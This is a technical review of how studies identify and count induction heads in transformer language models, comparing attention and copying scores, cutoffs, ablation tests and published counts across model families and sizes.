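Several later surveys use these OPT-66B results to justify dropping the copying score. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, by Crosbie and Shutova, cites them to support the view that copying is too common to single out induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* repeats the argument but wrongly states that Bansal and colleagues removed heads in ascending order of copying score. They removed heads in order of importance to the tasks. If removing the lowest-scoring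 heads first had lowered the total copying score in a straight line, all heads would have to copy about equally well. The actual result shows only that copying is spread across important and unimportant heads.

The argument shows that copying alone would be a poor test, but the definition requires an induction head to both match prefixes and copy, so heads that copy without matching prefixes don't affect the count. The count does depend on how many heads match prefixes but fail to copy, which the OPT-66B study doesn't report. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge in a footnote that prefix matching is a proxy, and that confirming a true induction head requires checking its mechanism.

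*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* comes closer to answering this. Its copying score, unlike that of Olsson and colleagues, uses the repeated sequence itself. It measures the head's effect on the logit of the correct next token relative to its effect on 512 random tokens that aren't in the sequence. Zero is therefore neutral, and a negative score means that the head lowers the correct token's logit relative to the random ones. The paper counts a head as an induction head if it is above the 95th percentile on both the attention and copying scores, which gives 15 of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads and 5 of Gemma-2-9B's 672. The attention score alone would give about 51 and 34.

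These numbers probably overstate the problem. A head that copies to some extent still fails the copying test if it isn't in the top 5% of heads. But some failing heads clearly have another function. The same study identified 20 heads in each of these two models that carry a user's stated opinion towards the model's answer. Five of them in Mistral-7B and three in Gemma-2-9B pass the attention cutoff, but none passes the copying cutoff.

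*Mechanistic Data Attribution* traced training examples less well with prefix matching, which scores only attention, than with its standard measure (how far the head raises the logit of the token it should copy). This is the main evidence from training data against attention-only tests.

This is weaker evidence about surveys than it seems. A head's W_V and W_O affect what it writes but not its own attention pattern, so an attention-only measure can't detect the effect of half of the head's weights. It would be surprising if it did as well as a measure that used all of them.

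The same study also has evidence on the other side, from tracking the strongest induction head in Pythia-14M during training. It measured how much setting the head's output to zero lowered the correct token's logit. This effect grew at the same time as the prefix-matching score and responded in the same way to changes in the training data. The result covers only one of the model's 24 heads, chosen because it was strong, so it can't rule out that larger models have heads that match prefixes without copying.

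Attention scores can also miss heads that do copy. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trained models with a penalty on prefix-matching attention. Some learned to repeat random sequences anyway, by reading from a position one step away from the usual target. The copying score of Olsson and colleagues would miss this too, because the token the head attends to isn't the one it copies. Measuring the head's effect on the correct next token would catch it. The penalty forced this solution, though, and it isn't clear how often models learn it without one.

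*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) scores prefix matching with value-weighted attention, which also accounts for the size of the vector the head reads from each position. This discounts heads that attend to the right token but move almost nothing from it. Value-weighted attention can't separate induction heads from suppression heads, because size doesn't show whether a head raises or lowers the token's logit. To tell them apart, a survey needs the sign of the head's effect on the correct token's logit, which it can compute from the repeated sequences it already uses for the attention scores.

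## Turning scores into a count: how much the cutoff matters

Induction scores form a continuum, so any count of induction heads depends on the chosen cutoff, which can change the count by a factor of ten.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the top-2% rule counts 3 of them as induction heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, identifies 5 by their behaviour. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, count 24 to 26 in copies of the model that they had trained further on particular tasks. The extra training may account for some of the gap, but the cutoffs probably account for most of it.

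### Fixed scores

The simplest rule is to count every head above a certain score. Crosbie and Shutova report that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 31 heads, have a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, with a highest score of 0.98. They take 0.3 as a sign of some specialisation, but in their experiments they remove the top 1% and the top 3% of heads rather than using 0.3 as the cutoff. The top 3% and the heads above 0.3 are about the same set in Llama-3-8B, but that need not be true of their other model, InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304 heads.

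With a fixed cutoff score, the count depends on what the heads do, and it is zero if no head in a model matches prefixes. The drawback is that the same score means different things on different tests. Crosbie and Shutova repeat a 50-token block four times, and a score of 0.98 is possible on that input only if they add up each token's attention to all its valid targets. Under the averaging that Olsson and colleagues use, a head at 0.3 would score 0.15. Applying the 0.3 cutoff to the averaged score would therefore require twice as much attention.

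### Top percentages and fixed numbers

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt's examples. To leave out the long tail of low-scoring heads, they took the top 2% of heads by each score, following earlier work on function vectors.

Because the rule sets the count as a fixed share of all heads, it gives about 3 induction heads in any model with 144 heads and about 20 in any model with 1,024. Even an untrained copy of Pythia-2.8B would have 20 by this rule.

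None of this harms the comparison Yin and Steinhardt wanted to make, and they don't present the 2% as a finding about how many induction heads exist. But their rule admits heads of different strength in different models. In their data, the average score of the top 2% falls somewhat as models grow, while the best head's score rises slightly.

Selecting a fixed number of heads makes the same problem worse. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* takes the 50 heads with the highest scores, which may be reasonable for one large model but would include about a third of all heads in GPT-2 small.

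*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* requires a head to pass two percentage cutoffs, so its count depends more on the data than it would with one. Its count of seven for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could have been anything from 0 to about 51. The count measures how far the tops of the two rankings overlap, not how strong the heads are. A model with weak induction heads could have a higher count than a model with strong ones if its two rankings overlapped more at the top.

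A study can also fix the share less visibly, by limiting how many heads it examines. Xu reports that 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, such as induction or attention to the previous token, in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters, and treats this stable share as a property of the models. But Xu classified only the 30 highest-ranked of 144 heads in the two smaller models, and the 80 highest-ranked of 384 in the larger one. Both are 20.8% of the total, so the share could not have exceeded that. Between 81% and 93% of the heads examined fitted one of the patterns, which is enough to produce the 17% to 19%.

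### An elbow in the ranked scores

Li and colleagues look for a natural break in the scores. They sort the heads from highest to lowest score and draw a straight line from the first point of the curve to the last. The elbow is the rank at which the curve lies farthest from this line, and they search for it only among the top 20% of ranks. They then combine the elbow with two fixed scores:

K = max(min(K_elbow, K_0.1), K_0.3)

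K_0.1 is the number of heads that score above 0.1, and K_0.3 is the number above 0.3. Suppose K_0.1 is 24 and K_0.3 is 9. The count is then 15 if the elbow comes at rank 15, 24 if it comes at rank 28, and 9 if it comes at rank 6. The count equals the elbow's rank only when that rank is between K_0.3 and K_0.1. Otherwise, the count is whichever of the two is closer to the elbow's rank.

The limits are useful because an elbow on its own depends on heads unrelated to induction. A model with more inactive heads has a longer tail, which flattens the straight line and moves the elbow further down the ranking. Two models with identical induction heads could then have different counts.

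The lower limit is also fairly permissive. The test input is two copies of 50 random tokens, on which a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. A head that scores 0.1 attends to the target about seven times as much as that, but still puts 90% of its attention elsewhere. This helps explain how 17% or 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small can qualify.

### Removing heads until induction fails

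Another approach counts induction heads by removing them, without using attention scores in the count. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) measures how well a model predicts B on 200 random sequences that contain a pair A B and end with a second A. It then removes heads one at a time in greedy order (the most damaging first) until 80% of that ability is gone. This takes 22 removals in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B.

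The greedy order gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest set, because some other combination of fewer heads might do the same damage. Checking every combination isn't feasible, because the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B form more than nine million sets of three alone.

The method also requires a model that passes the test. Venkatesh found no measurable induction in Pythia-160M, whose predictions of B were much worse than random guessing. But on the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, a Pythia model of the same size completed the pattern at least 93% of the time. So Venkatesh's result more likely reflects the test than a lack of induction heads.

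A bigger problem is that removal also identifies heads that induction depends on but that aren't induction heads. Wang measured how much better GPT-2 small predicts the second copy of a 128-token random block than the first. Replacing the outputs of the 5 induction heads with their averages eliminated 60.8% of this gain. Doing the same to a group of 30 heads that includes those 5, chosen because the model's weights link them closely to one another, eliminated 94.7%. Random groups of 30 heads, with as many heads in each layer as the chosen group, typically eliminated about 2%.

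Wang concludes that the other 25 heads contain redundant machinery for induction. Some of them may do induction weakly, but others may only supply information that the 5 induction heads need.

Xu has direct evidence that supplying heads matter this much. In three models with about 1 billion parameters, removing the 8 or 9 strongest previous-token heads cut accuracy on an induction test from between 1% and 5% to 0.3% or less. In a follow-up on how these heads develop during training, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Xu removed a single duplicate-token head from OLMoE. That head's attention to the induction target never rose above chance during training, but removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 points for random heads from the same layer. A count based only on removal would include such heads.

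### Xu's comparison of cutoffs

Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* shows most clearly how much the cutoff matters, because it combines an attention cutoff with a removal test and then varies the cutoff. It covers seven models. The smallest has 51 million parameters, and Xu trained it six times on short stories. It was too small for the induction test, so Xu tested it on retrieving a code word instead. The others are a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-type model, Pythia at 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, OLMo 1B, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that stores 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for any one token.

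Xu's procedure has three steps. The first ranks heads by how varied their outputs are over the course of training, measured by the participation ratio. This ratio is close to 1 if a head always writes in the same direction and higher if the direction depends on the input. The ranking finds specialised heads of all kinds, and in the 1-billion-parameter models it places many first- and second-layer heads above the induction heads, so Xu doesn't use it to decide which heads do induction.

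In the second step, Xu screens every head on the 2,000 test sequences (one A B pair, then a final A) by measuring its attention from the last token to six kinds of target: the induction target, the previous token, an earlier copy of the current token, the first token, the current token and the few tokens just before it. Xu converts each measurement to a selectivity and counts a head towards the induction circuit if its induction selectivity is at least 50×, even if the head attends more strongly to something else.

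In the third step, Xu sets the outputs of all the selected heads to zero at once and measures how often the model's top prediction is still B. As a control, Xu removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Xu also removes every head in those layers to show the largest possible effect.

The 50× cutoff came from one model, Pythia-410M. In that model, 11 heads have a selectivity of at least 50×, and removing them reduced accuracy from 3.7% to zero. Removing only the 8 heads above 100× reduced it to 0.10%, or 2 correct answers in 2,000 sequences, so the choice of 50× over 100× was based on 2 sequences.

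Xu later tested cutoffs from 2× to 100× on the three largest models. The table shows Xu's accuracies converted to correct answers out of 2,000.

| Model | Heads in total | Correct answers with no heads removed | Cutoff | Heads that pass | Correct answers after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 81 | 50× | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 81 | 30× | 6 | 1 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 81 | 10× | 11 | 0 |
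| OLMo 1B | 256 | 20 | 100× | 2 | 1 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 20 | 50× | 3 | 1 |
| OLMoE | 256 | 96 | 100× | 3 | about 1 |
| OLMoE | 256 | 96 | 50× | 4 | 0 |
| OLMoE | 256 | 96 | 30× | 4 | 0 |

In OLMoE, any cutoff between 30× and 50× gives the same 4 heads, because no head's selectivity falls in that range. In OLMo 1B, three heads pass at 50×, but two of them account for nearly all the measurable effect. The third has a selectivity of only 56×, and removing it along with the other two makes no visible difference.

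Pythia 1B has no such gap. Its scores fall gradually, so lowering the cutoff from 50× to 10× almost quadruples the count. Xu concludes that the full circuit has about 6 heads, because removing 3 still leaves some accuracy. But that conclusion depends on the difference between 5 and 1 correct answers out of 2,000. The test can show that the first 3 heads matter a great deal, but not whether the right number is 3, 6 or 11.

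### The noise floor

Xu also measures how selective heads look by chance. For each model, Xu computes the same selectivity 500 times with a randomly chosen position in place of the true target, and takes the 99th percentile as the noise floor. This floor is 1.98× in Pythia 1B and below 2× in the other models.

Counting every head above the noise floor gives 33 induction heads in Pythia 1B (25.8% of its heads), 12 in OLMo 1B (4.7%) and 70 in OLMoE (27.3%). With the same input and measurement, the 50× rule gives 3 in Pythia 1B.

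The two counts are compatible because the cutoffs require very different amounts of attention. In a 256-token sequence, the 50× cutoff requires a head to put about 20% of its attention on the target, while the 2× cutoff requires only about 0.8%. The 30 heads between the two cutoffs attend to the target more than chance predicts, but they may direct nearly all their attention elsewhere, so they don't necessarily do induction. In Pythia 1B, removing the 11 heads above 10× already reduces accuracy to zero, so the test can't show whether the other 22 contribute anything.

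Xu proposes a cutoff of 2× as a quick first filter, not as a definition of an induction head. It keeps every head above 10× in the five models checked and leaves 21% to 38% of heads for closer study.

Because so many heads are just above the floor, a small change in the floor can change the count a lot. Xu reports that in Pythia 1B, the floor rose from 1.45× to 1.98× between training step 80,000 and the end of training at step 143,000, while the number of heads above it fell from 43 to 33. Some of the heads that dropped out of the count may have changed little and dropped out because the floor rose.

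The 99th percentile of the random measurements is still a much better cutoff than their maximum. Over five checkpoints of Pythia 1B, the 99th percentile stayed between 1.45× and 2.08×, but the maximum ranged from 7× to 767×. At the end of training, the maximum was 482× and the most selective induction head reached only 182×, so a cutoff at the maximum would have given a count of zero.

Xu suggests that the share of heads above the floor depends on how many of a model's heads are attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of content. Three models are too few to establish this, and two of them don't fit it well. About 81% of the heads in OLMo 1B and 76% in OLMoE are sinks by Xu's classification, yet OLMo 1B has the smallest share of heads above the floor and OLMoE has the largest.

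### Low accuracy and unstable controls

Xu identifies the heads behind a behaviour that the models rarely show. With all heads in place, OLMo 1B predicts B on 1.0% of sequences, Pythia 1B on 4.05% and OLMoE on 4.8%. These rates are far above chance, since B comes from a pool of 9,900 tokens.

The single A B pair is a likely reason, since it gives a model much less evidence of repetition than a repeated block does.

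Some evidence suggests that the selected heads also matter outside this test. On ordinary web text, at positions where the next token had already appeared in the context, removing OLMoE's 4 heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

The random controls are less reassuring. Xu originally removed one random set of heads for each condition. At the 50× cutoff, removing the random set from OLMoE lowered accuracy from 4.8% to 1.3%, nearly three quarters of the drop from removing the selected heads. Xu attributes this to other heads in those layers that also contribute to induction.

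In Pythia 1B, by contrast, removing 11 random heads as a control for the 10× cutoff raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Xu then tried eight more random sets, which gave an average accuracy of 8.0% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%. The lowest is 84% below the original 4.05%, so that set of random heads would qualify as the induction circuit under an 80% criterion like Venkatesh's. Xu looked for a cause in several subsets of the heads but couldn't find a consistent one.

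The increase suggests that something in Pythia 1B suppresses copying when there is only one match, and that some of the random sets remove it. Copy-suppression heads are an obvious candidate, but Xu's six patterns don't include them. Whatever the cause, accuracy after removal in this model depends on more than how many induction heads are left. Accuracy varied much less in OLMo 1B, from 0.75% to 1.95% across the random sets.

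### Heads with more than one job

Any count also depends on whether a head can belong to more than one class. Head 14 of layer 11 in Pythia-410M has a selectivity of 287× for the first token and 124× for the induction target. A survey that labels each head only by its strongest pattern would count this one as an attention sink, even though removing it alone halves the model's accuracy on the induction test.

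Giving each head a single label can miss most of the induction heads. When Xu labelled the 30 highest-ranked heads of Pythia-410M by their strongest pattern, only one was labelled an induction head. Screening all 384 heads for induction selectivity alone found 11. Eight of these were missing from the top 30, and two of the other three had a different label. Xu thinks the 3 heads between 30× and 50× in Pythia 1B are also a mixture of sink and induction head.

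This mixture makes sense because an induction head normally attends to the first token when it finds no match. If a single matching token is weak evidence, a head may attend to the target on some sequences and to the first token on others, so its average shows both patterns. On a repeated block, the same head might look like an ordinary induction head. The number of mixed heads a survey finds therefore depends on the cutoff and the test input. A survey should score every head for induction separately instead of giving each one a single label.

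### What makes a count reusable

"Pythia 1B has 3 induction heads" is not a result that another researcher can use. "3 of 128 heads have an induction selectivity of at least 50× on 256-token sequences with one matching pair" is. To make a count reusable, a survey needs to report:

- the test input, including its length, the number of copies and whether it begins with a start token;
- the exact score, including how it handles several valid targets and what it divides by;
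- the cutoff, and the count at two or three other cutoffs, which shows whether the scores have a gap (as in OLMoE) or fall gradually (as in Pythia 1B);
- the total number of heads in the model, and whether a head can belong to several classes;
- for counts based on removal, the model's performance before any removal, what replaced each head's output, how much damage counted as failure, and the spread over several random sets of heads.

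Publishing the score of every head is better still, because readers can then apply a different cutoff without rerunning the model and see whether a difference between two models remains. This doesn't make scores from different tests comparable.

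## How many induction heads models have, from the smallest to the largest

Researchers have found induction heads in almost every language model they have searched that has two or more layers. Far fewer have published counts, nearly all of them for models with 100 million to 10 billion parameters.

### Which models have them

Olsson and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence, because they trained their own models instead of comparing models from different developers. Their 34 models include small ones with one to six layers, with and without MLPs. These small models have 12 heads per layer, so 12 to 72 in total. They trained a second set of small models on internet books alone, to see whether the data made a difference. Six full-scale models have 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest have the altered keys that let a single layer do induction.

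Every ordinary model with more than one layer formed induction heads, and no ordinary one-layer model did. Changing the dataset did not affect this.

The smallest possible number of induction heads seems to be one. In two-layer models without MLPs, Redwood Research often found a single previous-token head in the first layer and a single induction head in the second. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, examined another two-layer model and labelled its two highest-scoring second-layer heads as induction heads. They then measured the overlap between the directions each first-layer head writes to and those each second-layer head reads its keys from. The overlap was large only between the two previous-token heads and the top induction head, so the other labelled head may not use the standard circuit,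 and the model may have only one induction head.

A model also needs data in which induction is useful. Tom Lieberum reported in a comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues that models easily learned induction on a synthetic dataset with a context of only four tokens. He concluded that the minimum context length depends on how useful induction is for the data, not on the model.

A search for induction heads can mistake other heads for them, as in Xu's smallest model, which learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. In one training run, four of its 128 heads, all in the first layer, attended to the code word 42 to 95 times as much as to the average other position. Two would pass Xu's 50× cutoff if it applied to this test. But these heads retrieve the code word without matching a prefix. The code words came from a fixed list of 512, so a first-layer head could find one by recognising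 the word itself.

There is broad evidence that published models have induction heads, but most of it doesn't include counts. Lieberum applied the criterion of Olsson and colleagues to GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo, an open model family from EleutherAI. He used the opening of *Harry Potter* with its first paragraph repeated, and found candidates in both families. In GPT-2 XL, for example, head 20 of layer 21 attends from almost every token of the repeated paragraph to the token that followed it the first time. His interactive display shows attention and the effect on logits, so readers can check both parts of the definition, but he gave no total.

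The heatmaps in Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* cover models from toy to full-size public ones, including several small models that Nanda trained for interpretability research. A bright cell shows that a model has at least one head with the induction attention pattern. The mosaic doesn't measure copying, so a copy-suppression head would look just as bright.

Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, also found induction, but without scoring heads. The method was to shrink the input vector of one token by 5% and measure how much the vectors at later positions changed. Each input was 64 random tokens followed by a copy of them. In Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2 XL, the change peaked clearly 63 positions after the altered token, just before that token's second copy. An induction head at that position would use the altered token to predict the next one.

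Searches of models with more than 10 billion parameters show that induction heads persist at that size, but not whether there are 20 of them or 200. *FlexModel* (2023), which describes a tool for inspecting models that run across several processors, includes searches of Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. It reports "several" induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. Crosbie and Shutova scored all 2,304 heads of InternLM2-20B and found heads with notably high scores in various layers, but their 3% figure is for Llama-3-8B only. There is no count for OPT-66B either.

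### How many heads there are to count

Developers choose the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the width of each head (the length of its query and key vectors). The table gives these for the six full-scale models of Olsson and colleagues and for some of the models in Yin and Steinhardt.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Width of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
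| Anthropic | 13M | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
| Anthropic | 42M | 6 | 12 | 72 | 64 |
| Anthropic | 200M | 10 | 20 | 200 | 64 |
| Anthropic | 810M | 16 | 32 | 512 | 64 |
| Anthropic | 2.7B | 24 | 48 | 1,152 | 64 |
| Anthropic | 13B | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 128 |
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 64 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 36 | 20 | 720 | 64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6B | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 64 |
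| Pythia | 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 |
| Pythia | 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 256 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 128 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 128 |

The largest Anthropic model has 1,000 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 50 times as many heads. Even if induction heads made up a constant share of all heads, their number would therefore grow much more slowly than the number of parameters.

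Pythia-1B has only 128 heads because it has fewer layers than Pythia-410M and half as many heads per layer, each four times as wide.

The totals for the Anthropic models include both dense heads, which can attend to any earlier token, and local heads, which can attend only to tokens within a fixed distance. A local head might match prefixes in a short test but not when the earlier copy is far away. Counting both kinds together could understate the share of induction heads among the heads that can work over long distances.

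### The published counts

The next table collects counts for whole models, with the rule behind each.

| Model | Heads in total | Counted | Share | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-type, 124M | 144 | 5 or 6 | 3.5–4.2% | selectivity of at least 50× | Xu |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 2 | 1.4% | induction is the head's strongest pattern; only 30 heads examined | Xu |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 2.9% | selectivity of at least 50× | Xu |
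| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 2.3% | selectivity of at least 50× | Xu |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.2% | selectivity of at least 50× | Xu |
| OLMoE | 256 | 4 | 1.6% | selectivity of at least 50× | Xu |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | about 25 | 6.5% | prefix-matching score above 0.15 | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 22 | 5.7% | removals that destroy 80% of induction | Venkatesh |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 28 | 2.7% | removals that destroy 80% of induction | Venkatesh |
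| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | about 31 | 3% | prefix-matching score of at least 0.3 | Crosbie and Shutova |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 15 | 1.5% | top 5% on both attention and copying | *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | 7 | 0.7% | top 5% on both attention and copying | *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 5 | 0.7% | top 5% on both attention and copying | *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* |

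The share of heads counted as induction heads runs from 0.7% to 6.5%, mostly because the counting rules differ. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same total number of heads, but the induction head count for Llama 3 is more than four times as high. The Llama 3 count includes any head with enough attention, while the Llama 3.1 count includes only those that also rank high for copying. The difference is therefore not evidence that Llama 3.1 lost three quarters of the induction heads that Llama 3 had.

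Rows from the same study are easier to compare, but Xu's count for Pythia 160M isn't comparable with Xu's others. It comes from the strongest-pattern labels, which mark only one of the 11 induction heads in Pythia 410M. The Pythia counts of 2, 11 and 3 therefore mix two counting rules.

Several other studies name induction heads without counting them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) scored all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B and found a highest induction score of 0.94. Three more induction heads are among 15 heads that the study selected by a different measure, so the model has at least four, or about 2% of its heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled induction heads in GPT-2 small only among the top 10 by score, which caps the number at 10. They also studied BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, but to compare heads with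 known roles, not to count induction heads.

*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that 5 of the 192 heads (2.6%) are induction heads in a model that compresses its keys and values. It measured attention to tokens that follow a matching prefix in 50 passages from short stories. This is a looser test than one on random tokens, because in ordinary text a head can attend to a likely next word without having matched anything.

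Qwen models have many published scores but no count as simple as those in the table. Venkatesh's heatmaps show high-scoring heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, though Qwen2.5-7B has fewer than Pythia-6.9B.

### Whether the number grows with size

Xu concludes that induction circuits stay at 3 to 11 heads in models with 124 million to a billion parameters, and that their size is "sublinear in total head count". If so, a model with twice as many heads would have fewer than twice as many induction heads.

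Xu's data for this comparison cover the GPT-2-type model, Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. If all five had the same share of induction heads, it would be about 2.3%, or 27 out of 1,168 heads (taking six for the GPT-2-type model). The expected counts would then be about 3, 9, 3, 6 and 6, while the actual counts are 6, 11, 3, 3 and 4. With counts this small, differences of this size are common by chance. A chi-squared test of a constant share gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the data don't rule out a constant share.

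Fitting a growth curve leads to the same problem. If the count is proportional to the total number of heads raised to some power b, then b = 1 means proportional growth and b below 1 means the count grows more slowly than the total. Xu counts three to six induction heads in the GPT-2-type model, depending on the cutoff. The best fit for the five models is b = 0.6 if that model has six and almost exactly 1 if it has three. Fitting only the three Pythia models, despite their mixed counting rules, gives a b of about 1.4, which would mean that induction heads increase faster than heads in general.

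The conclusion depends on whether one small model has three or six induction heads. The five models also differ in training data, architecture and position encoding, any of which could affect the count more than size does.

With Xu's noise floor, a lower cutoff, 26 heads in Pythia 160M (18.1%) count as selective for the induction target, 71 in Pythia 410M (18.5%) and 33 in Pythia 1B (25.8%). The share above the noise floor rises from Pythia 410M to Pythia 1B, while the share above 50× falls slightly. Pythia 1B may have a larger share of heads that attend weakly to the target, but the noise floor includes heads that put less than 1% of their attention there.

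Venkatesh's removal counts are better evidence for sublinear growth, because they apply one rule to two models from the same family. From Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B, the total number of heads grows 2.7-fold, while the number of removals grows 1.3-fold, from 22 to 28. If removals had stayed a constant share of heads, the larger model would have had about 59. Both removal counts are upper limits, though, and may include supporting heads.

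Bayat Makou and colleagues' counts show a similar pattern. Their cutoff of 0.15 selects about 25 of 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B (6.5%) and about 75 of 704 in the four smaller Pythia models combined (10.7%). Both results are consistent with the number of induction heads increasing with model size, but more slowly than the total number of heads. Neither result comes from enough models to estimate how much more slowly.

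Having more induction heads also doesn't appear to bring a larger benefit, at least by the measure Olsson and colleagues use, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. After induction heads had formed, the difference was about 0.4 nats in every model with more than one layer, from the smallest to the one with 13 billion parameters. A nat is a unit of prediction error, and an improvement of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability.

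The constant gain is surprising because the largest model has more than 60 times as many heads as a two-layer one. Large models predict better at every position, but most of their advantage over small models arises within the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues note that the same 0.4 nats may be harder to achieve for a model that already predicts well, so a constant gain doesn't show that large and small models do the same amount of induction.

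### Whether the scores change with size

Induction scores are broadly similar across Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models, though the highest score rises slightly and the average of the top 2% falls slightly as model size increases.

The average could fall because individual induction heads get weaker. It could also fall with no change in their strength if the number of strong induction heads grows more slowly than the total, because the top 2% would then include more weak heads. Suppose two models each have eight heads that score 0.8, and their next best heads score 0.3. If the first model has 384 heads, its top 2% contains only the eight strong heads and averages 0.8. If the second has 1,024 heads, its top 2% contains 20 heads and averages 0.5.

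Larger models usually have more heads, so the highest score among them would tend to rise a little even if nothing else changed.

Olsson and colleagues describe three heads with prefix-matching scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94 in their model with 13 billion parameters. All three scores are above 0.5, the maximum under the method they describe, so their calculation probably sums each token's attention over all its valid targets, as Crosbie and Shutova's appears to. If so, a cutoff of 0.3 would mean roughly the same in both studies.

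The strongest induction head scores 0.98 in Llama-3-8B and 0.94 in Gemma-2-2B, so the strongest heads are close to perfect in models of very different sizes. The three studies used different inputs, so small differences between these scores are not meaningful.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared eight models by the induction score of their strongest head and by their gain from context. The rank correlation between the two was 0.57 (p = 0.139). With eight models, it would have to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The paper relies on removing heads within a model instead of on this comparison.

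Xu's selectivity numbers seem to contradict the rising maximum. The most selective induction head reaches 681× in the GPT-2-type model, 203× in Pythia 410M and 182× in Pythia 1B. If these multiples compare attention to the target with average attention to the other positions, the target receives about 73%, 44% and 42% of the head's attention. The large drop is between model families that differ in training data and position encoding, while the two Pythia models have nearly the same selectivity. Xu's input has only one matching token, which may also suit some families better than others.

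On Xu's test, with every head in place, the GPT-2-type model predicts the correct token 16.1% of the time, compared with 4.7% for Pythia 160M, 3.7% for Pythia 410M and 4.05% for Pythia 1B. The GPT-2-type model is the smallest of the four, and size makes little difference among the Pythia models.

### Whether larger models spread the work over more, weaker heads

Xu proposes that larger models have more induction heads and that each contributes less to induction. The idea came from an experiment on Pythia 410M, where removing the six heads ranked highest by Xu's training-based method lowered accuracy by only 43%. A similar removal in the GPT-2-type model had lowered it by 95%. Xu considered two explanations. Under "dilution", the heads are less selective and the model does less induction in total. Under "distribution", the total is the same but more heads share it, and the first removal left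 most of them in place.

Xu then removed larger and better-chosen sets. The table converts the accuracies to correct answers out of 2,000.

| Heads removed from Pythia 410M | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| 6 highest-ranked heads, mostly not induction heads | 42 |
| 3 heads with an induction pattern as their strongest or second strongest | 17 |
| 8 heads with selectivity of at least 100× | 2 |
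| 11 heads with selectivity of at least 50× | 0 |

Xu concludes that "distribution wins". The experiment shows that the first removal missed important heads, but the accuracies don't measure whether the total amount of induction stayed the same. The model also started with far fewer correct answers than the GPT-2-type model did, which would fit dilution just as well as distribution.

The three-head result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the work is spread widely. Removing 3 of the 11 heads eliminated 77% of the correct answers, and removing just one of the three, head 14 of layer 11, halves accuracy. If the 11 heads shared the work evenly and could partly replace one another, removing three should have eliminated far fewer correct answers. The three seem to be the ones that Xu's ranking had already found, which would exclude the most selective head, at 203×, and another at 177×.

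Accuracy is a crude measure of how much each head contributes. A prediction counts as correct only if B is the model's first choice among all possible tokens, and a model that succeeds 3.7% of the time probably has B only narrowly ahead in many of those cases. A small drop in B's logit could then turn most of them into failures. Measuring the effect on that logit would show each head's contribution more directly. Xu also lists no random-head removals for comparison, and random removals in Pythia 1B changed accuracy a great deal.

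Xu's study gives little support for a trend with model size. In Pythia 160M, removing two heads cut the correct answers from 94 to 1. Removing two or three heads also eliminated more than 90% of the correct answers in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Pythia 410M, which has the most heads of any model in the study, needed more than three removals for a comparable loss. If these results show a pattern, the task is spread across the most heads in the model with the most heads, not the one with the most parameters.

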